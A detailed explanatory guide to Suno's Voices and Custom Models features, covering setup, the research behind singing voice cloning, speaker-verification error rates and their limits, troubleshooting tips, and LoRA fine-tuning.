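4. Supply between 15 seconds and 4 minutes of audio, then select the best passage, up to 2 minutes long.
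5. Play the preview. If it sounds noisy, distant or distorted, start again with a better recording. Otherwise, press Use Voice.
6. Read the phrase on the screen aloud, so that Suno can compare it with the singing.
7. Fill in the optional profile: your skill level as a singer, an image and a name for the Voice.
8. Tick the box to confirm that you have the right to use the voice, and press Save.
9. Suno loads the new Voice into the Create form. Enter lyrics, a style description and a title, check the model, set Audio Influence fairly high and press Create.

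The saved Voice appears in the Add Voice list in later sessions. Suno has not explained what the skill level changes. To find out, a user could save the same recording twice with different levels and compare the songs.

The model in the last step changed in September 2026, and Voices now runs on the v6 family. Suno's *Voices FAQ* is out of date and still tells users to select v5.5, warning that other models don't support Voices. Paying subscribers should probably start with v6 rather than v6-wild.

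The Voices button replaced the old Personas button, and style Personas are now in the same menu. A user who selects a style Persona by mistake will probably hear a different singer.

### Who can use it, and with how much audio

| | With v5.5 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where users could set up a Voice | Web only until August | Web, iOS and Android |
| Length on the web | 15 seconds to 4 minutes, of which Suno uses up to 2 | No published change |
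| Length on phones | Not available until August | Reportedly at least 1 minute |
| Age | 18 or over | No published change |
| Location | Not available everywhere | No published change |
| Model | v5.5 | v6 family |
| Plan | Pro and Premier; free trial from August | Paid plans; free access unclear |

The one-minute minimum comes from RouteNote's *Suno brings Voices to its mobile app for iOS and Android* and conflicts with the 15 seconds Suno gives for the web. The phone apps may have a stricter rule, or RouteNote may have mistaken a recommendation for a requirement. In *Your Voice, Reimagined* (2026), Suno's Henry Phipps had already advised web users to record at least a minute if they could. A recording of a minute or more meets both minimums.

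Suno says that some users can't get Voices where they live and that it hopes to expand access, but its help pages don't list the countries. An adult who can't find the button may live somewhere Voices isn't offered, although on a phone, updating the app is worth trying first.

### How a short recording can steer a singing model

Suno has not published its method for Voices and says only that the feature captures the "essence" of a voice. The explanation below is based on open research systems, and Suno's method may differ.

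Many of these systems use a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents how a voice sounds. A neural network that has learned to tell speakers apart produces the list from a recording. Two recordings of one person should give lists that point in nearly the same direction, even if the words differ. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a. If a voice had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (6, 8) would score exactly 1 because they point the same way. Real embeddings have many more numbers, but the calculation is the same. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) describes comparing the embeddings of the sample and the generated audio in this way as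 a standard test of voice cloning.

The same list can steer a generator. *Towards Unified Song Generation and Singing Voice Conversion with Accompaniment Co-Generation* (Zhang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes UniSinger, a system that attaches the singer's embedding to every time step of the request. The text description controls the general musical style, the lyrics control the words, and the embedding controls the finer qualities of the voice.

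For this to work, the model has to learn which information belongs to the voice. UniSinger first learned to generate songs from a description and lyrics alone. It then learned singing voice conversion, which makes one singer's performance sound like another's. In this stage, it received the linguistic content of a vocal, with the singer's identity largely removed, plus the singer's embedding, and had to rebuild the original. The embedding was the only good source of information about the singer's timbre, the colour of the voice, so the model learned to rely on it. Training then returned to song generation, using the same embeddings to control the singer.

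Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *YingMusic-SVC*, separate content, timbre and pitch more explicitly, using a different network to extract each. Before extracting the content, their software converts the singing into the voice of another, randomly chosen singer to disrupt traces of the original timbre that could otherwise be extracted along with the words. But Bai, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *HQ-SVC*, argue that modelling timbre and content separately loses acoustic detail and lowers quality.

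Other systems put the sample itself, rather than a summary of it, in front of the new song as audio tokens, and the model continues in the same voice. This preserves more detail, but *CoMelSinger* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that the sample's pitch and timing can also leak into the new melody. If Suno uses this approach, a user might hear traces of the song they recorded in songs that should have new tunes.

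### Why this is different from retraining

In both approaches, the sample is an input and the model stays the same. If θ stands for all of the model's adjustable numbers, the difference can be written as

- with a voice sample: p(song | lyrics, style, voice; θ)
- with fine-tuning: p(song | lyrics, style; θ for this user)

In the first case, every user shares the same θ and only the "voice" entry differs. In the second, the developer changes θ by training on the user's recordings. Researchers call the first approach zero-shot because the model needs no further training for a new voice. Chen and colleagues note that So-VITS-SVC and RVC, two popular open programs for converting singing, need fine-tuning on the target singer.

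Voices is probably zero-shot. Fifteen seconds is very little material for training, and Suno's instructions go straight from saving a Voice to using it, with no waiting period. But Music Business Worldwide writes that Suno strips the vocal from a library song "to train on", and Phipps says a longer recording gives Suno more to learn from. Neither describes the technical process, so both may be using these words loosely. Suno could also be running a very short training step, and users would have no easy way to tell.

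### How close the imitation gets

UniSinger is a useful comparison because, like Suno, it generates the vocal and the accompaniment together from text. Zhang and colleagues tested it against four other song generators on 500 clips of 15 to 20 seconds, in Chinese and English, covering five male and five female singers. They used an embedding model to score how closely each generated voice matched the real one. This model was different from the one that steered UniSinger, which makes the score harder to inflate.

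| System | Voice similarity | Speech sounds wrong |
|---|---|---|
| UniSinger | 68.85% | 19.61% |
| YuE | 65.15% | 22.14% |
| DiffRhythm+ | 64.21% | 20.72% |
| SongLM | 55.43% | 28.32% |
| ACE-Step | 52.32% | 26.72% |

The researchers then removed parts of UniSinger to see which mattered. Without the voice-conversion training, similarity fell to 53.24%, about the level of the weakest rivals. Supplying the embedding through a general control signal instead of at every time step lowered similarity to 50.24%, but it also lowered errors in the speech sounds to 18.23%. Supplying it at every time step therefore matched the voice more closely but made the words slightly less clear.

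UniSinger's lead over YuE is less convincing than it looks in the table. The test clips came from an internal collection that also seems to have supplied some of UniSinger's training data. Thirty listeners gave YuE the highest median rating for similarity. YuE has about twice as many parameters as UniSinger and was trained on 650,000 hours of audio.

Scores also depend on which embedding model computes them. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), a study of how speech systems reproduce queer and transgender voices, applied three models to the same output. For a system called ZONOS, similarity scores for these voices were significantly higher than for the comparison group with one model, significantly lower with another, and not significantly different with the third. A similarity of 69% from one study and 0.92 from another can't be compared directly.

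The figure of 0.92 comes from *SoulX-Singer* (Qian, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which tested a system that generates singing from written notes and lyrics. For 50 singers who were not in its training data, the system scored 0.922 for similarity in Mandarin and 0.914 in English. When the sample was in one language and the lyrics were in the other, a competing system, Vevosing, got 72% of the words wrong, apparently because pronunciation patterns carried over from the sample. SoulX-Singer got 11% wrong and still scored 0.898 for similarity. It is therefore possible to separate a voice from its language, but not every system does it well. A user who wants to sing in a second language on Suno can test this with one song before planning a whole project.

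No comparable test of Voices is available. These results make it plausible that Suno can produce a recognizable likeness from a short sample, but they don't show how good the likeness is.

### Making a better sample

An unaccompanied vocal is the safest choice. Suno accepts recordings with music and isolates the voice automatically, but it says voice-only recordings tend to give the cleanest results. *Poly-SVC* (2026) explains that separating vocals from accompaniment often leaves residual harmonies in the vocal. Software that copies the singer may treat those harmonies as part of the voice.

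Chen and colleagues measured a related problem by running an existing conversion system, Seed-VC, on clean lead vocals and then on the same vocals with backing singers mixed in. Errors in the transcribed lyrics rose from 10.9% to 17.3%, and listeners' ratings of voice similarity fell from 3.09 to 2.78. The automatic similarity score rose slightly, from 0.801 to 0.808, so it did not reflect the decline that listeners heard. The backing vocals were in the performance to be converted, not in the sample of the target voice, so the test is only indirect evidence about Suno.

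A producer who has a song's separate tracks should export the lead vocal without doubling, harmonies, reverb or delay. Qian and colleagues removed harmonies and reverb from commercial recordings before training on them, which suggests that isolating the vocal isn't enough. Singers who need a backing track to help them stay in tune can play it through headphones while recording.

A song from the user's library may be a good source for a Voice if it contains their real uploaded singing. If its vocal came from an earlier Voice, the new Voice will be copying an imitation, and any faults in the first will probably carry over, so it makes more sense to use the original recording.

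The room matters more than expensive equipment. Phipps recommends a quiet place with soft surfaces, such as a parked car or a room with a thick rug, and warns against bathrooms and hallways because they echo. Noise from televisions, traffic and fridges can spoil a recording. Whittaker also advises against singing at a whisper and against clipping, the distortion that occurs when a signal is too loud.

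The sample should also resemble the singing the user wants. Suno's instructions allow speaking as well as singing, but speech doesn't show how a voice sounds on long or high notes. Phipps notes that an intimate folk voice can seem flat in energetic pop. A baritone who records only soft verses gives Suno no example of his loud chorus voice, so the model has to infer it.

Chen and colleagues tried to solve this problem inside their model by adding a correction to a fixed embedding. The correction depends on the pitch being sung, so high notes can sound brighter and low notes fuller. The measured benefit was small. Removing the correction lowered one automatic rating of listening enjoyment from 5.79 to 5.75 on clean vocals and left similarity almost unchanged. Their evidence supports the idea that timbre varies with pitch, but it doesn't show that recording a sample with a wide pitch range will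 make a large difference on Suno.

A sample of one to two minutes is a reasonable compromise, with comfortable low and high notes sung in the style of the planned song. Notes the singer can barely reach are better left out, since the model might copy the strain. Singing several melodies may also make it less likely that one of them will appear in new songs. Suno keeps a list of Voices, so someone with two very different ways of singing, perhaps one soft and one loud, can save a Voice for each.

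Phipps tells users to sing freely and not worry about a flawless take. A wrong note carries little information about timbre, but a humming fridge affects the whole recording.

### Audio Influence and the Style field

For a song with a Voice, Suno recommends setting Audio Influence "up fairly high" but gives no number. If the singer doesn't sound like the user, Suno suggests turning it up further. Whittaker warns that too much can introduce unnatural noises or glitches, or make the performance rigid. Both pieces of advice date from v5.5, and Shulman's launch post for v6 doesn't mention Voices.

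Suno may be using the technique that would also suit Style Influence, here applied to predictions made with and without the voice sample:

result = without + w × (with − without)

At w = 0 the sample has no effect, and at w = 1 the model uses its ordinary prediction. Higher values push the result further toward whatever distinguishes the sample, including its background noise. This would explain why a high setting can improve the likeness but also bring out faults in the recording. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier singing converter, LDM-SVC, that uses this technique, but there is no direct evidence that Suno does.

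The easiest way to find a good setting is to keep the lyrics, style description and Voice the same and generate at, say, 60%, 75% and 90%. This costs 30 credits and gives six songs. It is better to judge each setting by both of its songs, because songs from the same request can differ by chance.

When a song uses a Voice, Whittaker finds that too many adjectives about the singer in the Style field pull the result away from the user's natural character. Suno's own example, "Country ballad, acoustic", describes only the music. The Magic Wand may add phrases such as "raspy female lead", so it helps to check the expanded text before pressing Create. For the same reason, it makes sense to set Variety to 0 in v6.

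### Fixing common problems

The last column shows where each suggestion comes from. "Inferred" means the suggestion follows from the research systems or from how Suno's controls work, but Suno has not confirmed it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try first | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A completely different singer | The Voice isn't loaded, or a style Persona is selected | Select the Voice again and check the model | Whittaker; Persona cause inferred |
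| A singer who is only vaguely similar | Audio Influence is low, or the Style field describes someone else | Raise the slider; delete words about the singer | Suno; Whittaker |
| Dull or flat tone | The recording is muffled, or the singing is too gentle for the genre | Record closer to the microphone and with more energy, or choose a quieter genre | Phipps; partly inferred |
| Metallic sounds, glitches or ghostly harmonies | Music, echo or noise in the sample, or too much Audio Influence | Use an unaccompanied recording, then lower the slider a little | Suno; Whittaker |
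| Strained high notes | The sample has no high notes, or the melody is too high for the voice | Add comfortable high notes to the sample; ask for a lower key | Inferred |
| Traces of the recorded song's melody | Pitch and timing leak from the sample | Lower Audio Influence; record a different tune | Inferred |
| Unnatural phrasing | The lyrics have too many syllables or awkward stresses | Simplify the line and sing it aloud before generating | Whittaker |
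| The voice changes during the song | The model loses consistency over a long track | Try Max Mode | Suno |
| Suno can't hear the microphone | The browser or device is blocking it, or another app is using it | Check permissions and the selected input, then refresh, or upload a file | Whittaker |

Strained high notes can also occur when a melody is pitched for a singer of the opposite sex. Chen and colleagues move the melody by an octave when converting between male and female voices, because large differences in range can cause instability. Suno's Create form has had a Vocal Gender option on the web and in the phone apps. If the option is available with a Voice, setting it to match the recording may help.

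Changing several things at once makes it hard to tell which one worked. A bad sample affects every song, so it is worth listening to the recording again before adjusting the sliders. Re-recording probably also uses fewer credits, since Suno's instructions mention no charge for creating a Voice, while each further attempt at a song uses at least 10 credits.

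## How Suno checks that a voice belongs to the user

Before Suno saves a new Voice, the user has to read a short phrase aloud. Suno checks that the user said the words on the screen and compares the speaking voice with the singing voice in the sample. Suno says this protects people, including collaborators, creative partners and public figures, from unauthorized use of their voices.

Suno introduced the checks with v5.5 in March 2026 and has not published any change to them since. Replacing the music model in September probably made little difference to the checks, because Suno compares the two recordings before it generates any music.

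### What each check prevents

Suppose someone uploads a famous singer's vocal. The voice comparison is meant to stop that person from passing by reading the phrase in their own voice. The word check stops them from passing with a clip from an old interview with the singer, which would match the vocal but is very unlikely to contain the phrase.

The phrase needs to be unpredictable because, if Suno always used the same sentence, one recording of the singer saying it would pass the check every time. Shulman calls it "a random phrase". The protection this gives depends on how many phrases Suno can choose from, a number it has not published.

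Genuine users have to pass both the word check and the voice comparison, and each adds to the chance of wrongly rejecting them. If the word check wrongly failed 1% of genuine users and the voice comparison 2%, about 3% would fail at least one. An impostor who reads the phrase correctly then only has to pass the voice comparison.

### How the software reaches a decision

Deciding by computer whether two recordings come from the same person is called speaker verification. Suno hasn't published its method. The usual approach is to compare the speaker embeddings of the two recordings by their cosine similarity. If s is the embedding of the singing and p is the embedding of the spoken phrase, the software accepts the user when

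similarity(s, p) ≥ t

Here t is a threshold the developer chooses. Some systems calculate the score with a statistical model instead, but they also need a threshold.

Any threshold can produce two kinds of error. A false rejection turns away the real singer, and a false acceptance lets an impostor through. Take five genuine pairs of recordings that score 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.71, and five pairs from different people that score 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.52. These scores are invented, but they show the trade-off:

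| Threshold | Genuine users rejected | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.4 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

At a threshold of 0.4, both error rates are 20%. This shared value is the equal error rate, a single number that researchers use to compare systems. A lower rate means that the software tells people apart better. Random guessing gives 50%.

A company can set its threshold at a different point. For Suno, a false rejection annoys a paying customer, while a false acceptance lets someone use another person's voice. Suno has not said how it balances these two errors, and it publishes no error rates for Voices.

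### What the error rates would mean in practice

Imagine 100,000 attempts to create a Voice, 1% of them by impostors. That makes 99,000 genuine attempts and 1,000 false ones.

| Equal error rate | Genuine users rejected | Impostors accepted | Share of all rejections that are genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,980 | 20 | 67% |
| 15% | 14,850 | 150 | 95% |

Even with the better system, two out of three rejections are mistakes, because genuine users outnumber impostors 99 to 1. So a rejection is weak evidence that someone was trying to steal a voice.

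The 1% is an assumption, and Suno has not published the real figure. If 10% of the attempts came from impostors, ten times as many would get through at the same error rate.

### Why speech is hard to match with singing

Verification works very well on ordinary speech. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on voice identity, cites equal error rates of 0.87% and 0.39% on a standard test of recorded celebrity speech. It warns against assuming that such results hold under different conditions, and Suno's comparison differs from that test in several ways.

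People usually sing across a wider range of pitches than they speak, and a song can change both their average pitch and their formants, the resonances that help to distinguish one vowel from another. *Why Did the x-Vector System Miss a Target Speaker?* (González Hautamäki and Kinnunen, 2020) studied nearly 290,000 pairs of recordings in which both came from the same celebrity. Of the differences it measured, a difference in average pitch best predicted a low score, followed by differences in formants.

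A singer may hold one vowel for several seconds, so a sung passage can contain far fewer speech sounds than a spoken passage of the same length. Yang and colleagues explain that an embedding depends partly on which sounds the recording contains. Suno's phrase is also short, so the software has little speech to work from.

Singing a loud chorus takes more vocal effort than reading a sentence off a screen. Yang and colleagues cite research in which verification was much less accurate when shouted or whispered speech was compared with normal speech.

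Suno isolates the vocal in the sample, but any instruments or backing singers that remain can affect the embedding. The spoken phrase contains neither.

Singers also change their voices on purpose to suit a song. Chowdhury, Cozzo and Ross (2020) point out in *JukeBox* that this makes recordings of one singer less alike and recordings of different singers more alike. Both effects make it harder to find a good threshold.

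### Tests on singers

*JukeBox* is a collection of 7,000 songs by 936 singers in 18 languages. Chowdhury and colleagues used it to test three verification systems trained on speech. On recordings of 118 people speaking, the equal error rates were between 3.8% and 7.9%. On pairs of songs by 98 singers, they rose to between 24.5% and 31.8%. Further training on singing lowered the rates only a little, to between 23.6% and 26.4%.

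The researchers also tried a stricter threshold, which accepted only 1% of impostors. At that threshold, one system recognized 91% of genuine pairs in speech but only 25% in singing. In the example of 100,000 attempts, it would accept 10 impostors and reject about 74,500 genuine users. Suno would struggle to sell a feature that rejected so many genuine users, so its check is presumably either more accurate or more lenient.

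These systems are now six years old, and the test compared songs with other songs, many of them with instruments and backing singers. Suno compares singing with speech, which makes matching harder, but its users can supply a clean solo recording.

Torres, Lattner and Richard (2023) came closer to Suno's task in *Singer Identity Representation Learning using Self-Supervised Techniques*, where one test set contained both speech and singing by the same 12 people. The best speech-trained system had an equal error rate of 0.28% on a set containing only speech, but 13.99% on the mixed set. The paper's text puts the best results on the mixed set below 10%, but its results table shows no system below 13.99%. The table is more likely to be right because it lists each system separately.

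Even 13.99% may understate how hard Suno's comparison is, because the mixed set presumably included some easier pairs that matched speech to speech or singing to singing. But the clips were only four seconds long, and Suno's longer singing samples should make the task easier.

On a third set, in which 20 singers used a wide variety of techniques, the speech-trained systems had equal error rates of 36% to 41%. Torres and colleagues then trained models on about 940 hours of singing, and the best reached 29.7% on this third set. On the mixed set, none did better than 23.7%, so training on singing alone made the models worse at the task most like Suno's. A good verifier for Voices probably needs to be trained on speech and singing from the same people. Suno can collect such pairs because every successful setup produces one, but it has not said whether it trains on them.

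Newer software still makes many errors when telling singers apart. *Line-Level Singer Diarization in Multi-Member Pop Songs* (Ng, November 2026) used 43 songs by K-pop groups to test whether software could judge if two lines of a song had the same singer. Two systems trained on speech had equal error rates of 27.8% and 30.7%. Training on singing lowered these rates to 26.7% and 26.5%, and combining the two systems gave 25.7%.

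This test was unusually hard because members of a pop group often have similar styles and many of the lines were very short. In a related test, Ng had the software group all of a song's lines by singer. It placed 72% of lines correctly overall, but only 57% of those under 1.5 seconds. Separating the lead vocal from the backing singers helped more than switching to a better embedding model. These findings suggest that a longer, cleaner sample may make verification in Voices more reliable as well as improve the songs.

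Research on speech and singing together is mostly about generating them. *Everyone-Can-Sing* (2025) relied on listeners to judge how similar a singing voice is to a speaking voice, because no automatic measure was reliable. *UniVoice* (2026) introduced a test with 60 songs in 12 styles, partly to see whether generated speech and singing sound like the same person. Neither measured how often software correctly matches a real person's speech with their singing. The mixed test from 2023, which involved only 12 people, therefore seems to be the closest published guide to Suno's task.

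### When a speaking voice changes

Larger and newer tests cover changes within speech. *INTERBIAS-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for 12 speech models under many conditions. The table shows average equal error rates for the changes most relevant to singing.

| Change | Both recordings normal | Both recordings changed | One normal, one changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful voice | 8.3% | 19.1% | 25.6% |
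| Shouting | 14.8% | 14.8% | 16.2–17.1% |
| Whispering | 14.8% | 15.7% | 20.9% |
| Slowed speech | 10.8% | 16.7% | 35.0–35.1% |

In each row, errors were most common when the two recordings differed in style. The recordings Suno compares always differ in this way, unless the user's sample is spoken. Slowing speech down had the largest effect. Singers also stretch words, but slowing a whole recording with software only crudely imitates a held note.

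The averages probably overstate how badly a purpose-built verifier would do, because five of the 12 models were general speech models that had not been trained to compare speakers. Across the whole benchmark, those five had equal error rates of 33% to 42%, compared with 10% to 18% for the other seven. Kamel and colleagues also could not confirm that every result came from the model named beside it, lacked complete lists of the recordings compared, and did not test singing. The general pattern is therefore more useful here than the exact figures.

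Shouting made less difference than the older research cited by Yang and colleagues suggests. Newer models may be less affected by vocal effort, or the recordings in the two tests may have differed too much for a fair comparison.

People can also change their voices deliberately. González Hautamäki and Kinnunen describe earlier research in which 60 Finnish speakers tried to sound older or younger. When the men imitated a child, the equal error rate rose from about 1.6% to about 25%.

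*Speech After Gender* (Netzorg, Cote and colleagues, 2024) studied a more skilled group, three trans-feminine voice teachers. Each read the same six sentences in up to 27 voices, with different combinations of pitch, resonance and vocal weight (roughly, how heavy or buzzy the voice sounds). Two verification systems had equal error rates below 1% on ordinary speech, but 21.5% and 29.0% on these recordings. When the same teacher used two very different voices, the software nearly always attributed them to different people.

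Human listeners did poorly as well. Netzorg and colleagues found that non-experts gave the correct answer 59% of the time and the voice teachers 63%, in a task where guessing would be right half the time. Listeners also struggle with singers. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that even genuine recordings of the same singer scored only about 70% for similarity. If Suno asked an employee to settle a disputed rejection by ear, the result might not be much more reliable.

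Three expert voice teachers aren't typical of Suno's users. Their results are most relevant to someone who sings in a character voice or whose voice has changed since an old recording.

### Synthetic speech

Synthetic speech is a known weakness of voice checks because the software measures how similar two voices sound, and a good synthetic copy is designed to sound like its target. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that a close match can show that two recordings share vocal features without showing that the person spoke. They cite a 2025 study of voice clones of more than 200 people, in which listeners judged a clone and the real person to be the same speaker about 80% of the time but correctly recognized a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

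Suno's random phrase protects well against old recordings but less well against synthetic speech. A service can add software that looks for signs of artificial audio, but Yang and colleagues report that no single sign is common to all synthetic speech. The signs vary with the speaker, the speech sounds and the program that made the audio. A detector that works well on speech from familiar programs may therefore miss speech from a new one.

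One newer approach compares a suspicious recording with genuine recordings of the person it resembles. This could help protect well-known singers, since there is plenty of genuine audio to compare. It is less practical for a private person whose voice Suno has never encountered. *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal* (2025) addresses the similar problem of identifying singers when some of the recordings are fake.

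Limiting the number of attempts also makes it harder for an impostor to pass. If an impostor had an independent 15% chance of passing each time, five attempts would give a 56% chance of passing at least once. Real attempts with the same voice aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but unlimited attempts would still weaken the check. ElevenLabs, another company that offers voice cloning, lets users who fail every attempt try again after 24 hours, according to its help page *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*.

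Suno has not said whether it tests for synthetic speech or limits verification attempts. It may do both and prefer not to say so. Suno says people can report a Voice in the app, but because Voices are private, someone whose voice has been copied may not find out until a song appears in public.

### What a successful check proves

A pass means that Suno detected the right words and that the two recordings were similar enough to meet its threshold. Yang and colleagues recommend treating a voice match as evidence of a certain strength, rather than as proof of identity. The strength depends on how much more likely a genuine user is to pass than an impostor:

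- at a 2% equal error rate, 98% ÷ 2% = 49 times as likely
- at a 15% equal error rate, 85% ÷ 15% = about 6 times as likely

For an ordinary user, either figure is reassuring, because most people are honest. In a dispute, a pass may not be enough. If the other evidence made it equally likely that the user was genuine or an impostor, a pass would leave a 2% chance of an impostor in the first case and 15% in the second. Suno publishes no error rates, so an outsider can't tell how much weight a pass deserves.

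Even a perfect match would not prove consent. Suppose a band's singer reads the phrase so that the guitarist can make one demo. She took part willingly, but the recording doesn't show whether she agreed to an album, or whether the guitarist may keep using her voice after she leaves the band. A short written agreement would be much better evidence of what she agreed to.

The user ticks a box to promise that they have the right to use the voice, but Suno's instructions don't describe any check of that promise. A matching voice also doesn't show who owns the recording in the sample. The ownership check on tracks uploaded for a Custom Model is even weaker. Whether a particular use of someone's voice is lawful depends on contracts and the law on likeness.

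Suno's instructions also mention the phrase only as a step in creating a Voice. Anyone with access to the account could presumably use the saved Voice later, so passing the check is weak evidence of who made a later song. The check also doesn't establish whether the singer would approve of the lyrics.

### What to do if Suno rejects the real singer

Suno advises reading the phrase clearly in a quiet place. If that doesn't work, the research suggests making the two recordings more alike. The steps below start with the easiest:

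1. **Read the exact words again.** Skipping or changing a word may fail the first check even if the voice matches. A steady pace and a quiet room help with both checks.
2. **Use the same microphone and room for both recordings.** Differences in equipment and echo can lower the score. ElevenLabs gives its own users similar advice, telling them to make the microphone recording sound like the audio they uploaded.
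3. **Replace a sample that contains music or other singers.** Sonilo describes an informal test with three files. An unaccompanied vocal and a vocal with light music both worked, but a full mix with the vocal buried in it failed verification. This was one person's experience, though it fits Ng's finding that isolating the lead singer helps.
4. **Choose a passage closer to the speaking voice.** Clear words at a comfortable pitch should be easier to match than falsetto, shouting or long held notes.
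5. **Read with some of the character of the singing.** *HOW TO USE SUNO VOICE (SUNO 5.5 TUTORIAL)* (2026) recommends speaking the phrase in a style similar to the sample. This is a tip from one user, but Kamel and colleagues also found fewer errors when the styles matched.
6. **Record a new sample.** An old recording may no longer match well, because voices change with age, illness and training. Someone with a cold may do better to wait until it has passed.

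The fourth step can lead to worse songs, because a sample close to speech gives Suno less information about how the user sings. A passage that runs from a quiet verse into the chorus may be a good compromise. If Suno still rejects it, the user can try the verse alone and check whether the resulting Voice works for louder songs.

Users who keep failing verification can contact Suno's support team. Suno doesn't describe an appeal or a manual review, so it is unclear what the team can do. At ElevenLabs, support staff can look into a failed verification and clear the failed attempts. Users may want to tell Suno which device they used, whether the sample contained music, and whether their voice has changed since the recording.

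A user may fail repeatedly without doing anything wrong. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison of four generations of verification software in which some people remained hard to recognize throughout, even as average accuracy improved. Someone who keeps failing can still generate the song with a synthetic singer, extract the instrumental stems and record their own vocal over them.

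## Training a Custom Model

A Custom Model imitates the style of a user's finished tracks, including their instruments, arrangement and mixing, while Voices imitates the user's singing.

### Building a model

The steps follow Suno's *Custom Models in v5.5*, with the naming step from Sonilo's *Suno v5.5 Custom Models* and some advice on choosing and testing:

1. Choose at least six finished tracks in one style.
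2. On the Create page, open the model menu and select Create Custom Model.
3. Upload the tracks one by one, or all together with Bulk Upload.
4. Confirm that you own the rights to every track.
5. Name the model, preferably after its style.
6. Check whether the screen shows a credit charge, then press Create Custom Model.
7. Wait two to five minutes. Sonilo reports that it can take up to an hour when Suno is busy.
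8. Select the new model in the model menu, enter lyrics and a style description, and press Create.
9. Make the same request on ordinary v6 and compare the songs. If the model has picked up the wrong things, change the set of tracks and build it again.

At launch, Suno said the feature was for tracks "made outside of Suno". Songs generated on Suno would be a poor choice anyway, because the model would mostly learn patterns that Suno already produces.

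Users can't adjust a finished model. Feld (2026) explains in *Suno Custom Models Review* that they can't add tracks or give some tracks more weight, so they have to delete the model and build a new one to change anything. Someone who fills all three slots has to delete a model before hearing its replacement, so it makes sense to keep one slot free.

The feature has changed in several ways since March:

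| | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | v5.5 | v6 |
| Plans | Pro and Premier | Pro, Premier and Platinum |
| Models per subscriber | Up to 3 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum number of tracks | 6 | 6 |
| Maximum number of tracks | Not published | Not published, but apparently higher since October |
| Charge for training | None mentioned | Reportedly 100 credits |
| Sharing | Not possible | Premier and Platinum only; up to 10 people per model |

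Roo Knows, the source for the 100 credits, wondered in September whether new Custom Models still ran on v5.5. Suno has since described the feature as a way to fine-tune v6, and it upgraded existing models automatically.

Suno introduced sharing on 15 October 2026. According to Blake Crosley, the limit of ten people includes pending invitations. In its announcement of sharing, Suno also promised "2x the inputs", which probably means it doubled the maximum number of tracks. It gave no figure and didn't make clear whether Pro subscribers also benefit.

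### What fine-tuning does

To fine-tune a generator that produces one token after another, the software converts each uploaded track to tokens and goes through them in order. At every point, it adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Over N tokens, it tries to reduce

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(next token | earlier tokens, request; θ)

If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.02, that token adds 3.9 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.10, it adds 2.3.

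Suppose a producer always cuts the drums for a bar before the chorus. Most songs don't do this, so the general model is unlikely to do it. Fine-tuning on the producer's tracks should make the model much more likely to do it, even when nobody mentions it in the Style field.

The formula includes a "request", but the user uploads audio without a style description. Suno has not said how it handles this. It may use software to write a description of each track, or it may train with a fixed label. The choice could affect how well a model keeps different styles apart.

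### Low-rank adaptation

Suno also hasn't said which parameters it adjusts. It could adjust all of them, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA) would take fewer computing resources because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of new ones. *From One-Shot Generation to Incremental Music Composition* (2026) used LoRA to teach a general language model to write and edit music in a text notation.

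LoRA is also common in models that generate audio. *ACE-Step* (2025) describes an open song generator whose developers trained one LoRA on rap and another on unaccompanied vocals. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version that lets users train a LoRA on "just a few songs" to capture their own style, which is very close to what Suno offers.

A neural network stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers, called matrices. If W is one of these, LoRA replaces it with

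W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Multiplying them produces a grid the same size as W. In a tiny example, let B be a column containing 1, 0 and 2, and let A be a row containing 3, 1 and 0. Then BA is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 |

Six trained numbers determine all nine numbers in the grid, but every row is a multiple of A, so the change can follow only one pattern. The rank is the number of patterns, here 1.

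The saving is much larger at realistic sizes. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16:

- Training the whole matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers
- Training B and A: (4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072 numbers

LoRA therefore trains 128 times fewer numbers. The language model in the notation experiment used a rank of 64, which would mean training 524,288 numbers for a matrix this size.

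Storage is a good reason to think Suno might use LoRA, since it may have to store three models for each paying subscriber. A full copy of a 3-billion-parameter model, the size of HeartMuLa's larger network, takes up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A LoRA addition 128 times smaller takes up 47 megabytes.

The short training time isn't enough to determine which method Suno uses. With enough hardware, Suno could adjust every parameter for a few hundred steps in the same few minutes. It could also skip training and calculate a summary of the tracks to add to each request, although "fine-tune" would then be misleading. The wait may also include time in a queue.

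Subscribers don't need to know the answer to use the feature, because they choose only the training tracks and can't set the rank or the length of training.

### How a small training set can go wrong

Six tracks of three and a half minutes each last 21 minutes, which is 126,000 tokens at HeartMuLa's rate of 100 tokens a second. A rank-16 LoRA has slightly more trainable parameters than that for a single matrix, and a model contains many matrices. The LoRA therefore has plenty of room to store details of the individual tracks along with the style they share.

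When this happens, the model is overfitting, which means it predicts the training tracks better and better but handles new requests worse. A user might ask for a sparse ballad and get the busy drum pattern from their dance tracks. Every song might open with the same filtered synth, or the two songs from one generation might be hard to tell apart. Changing the Style field will probably make little difference too.

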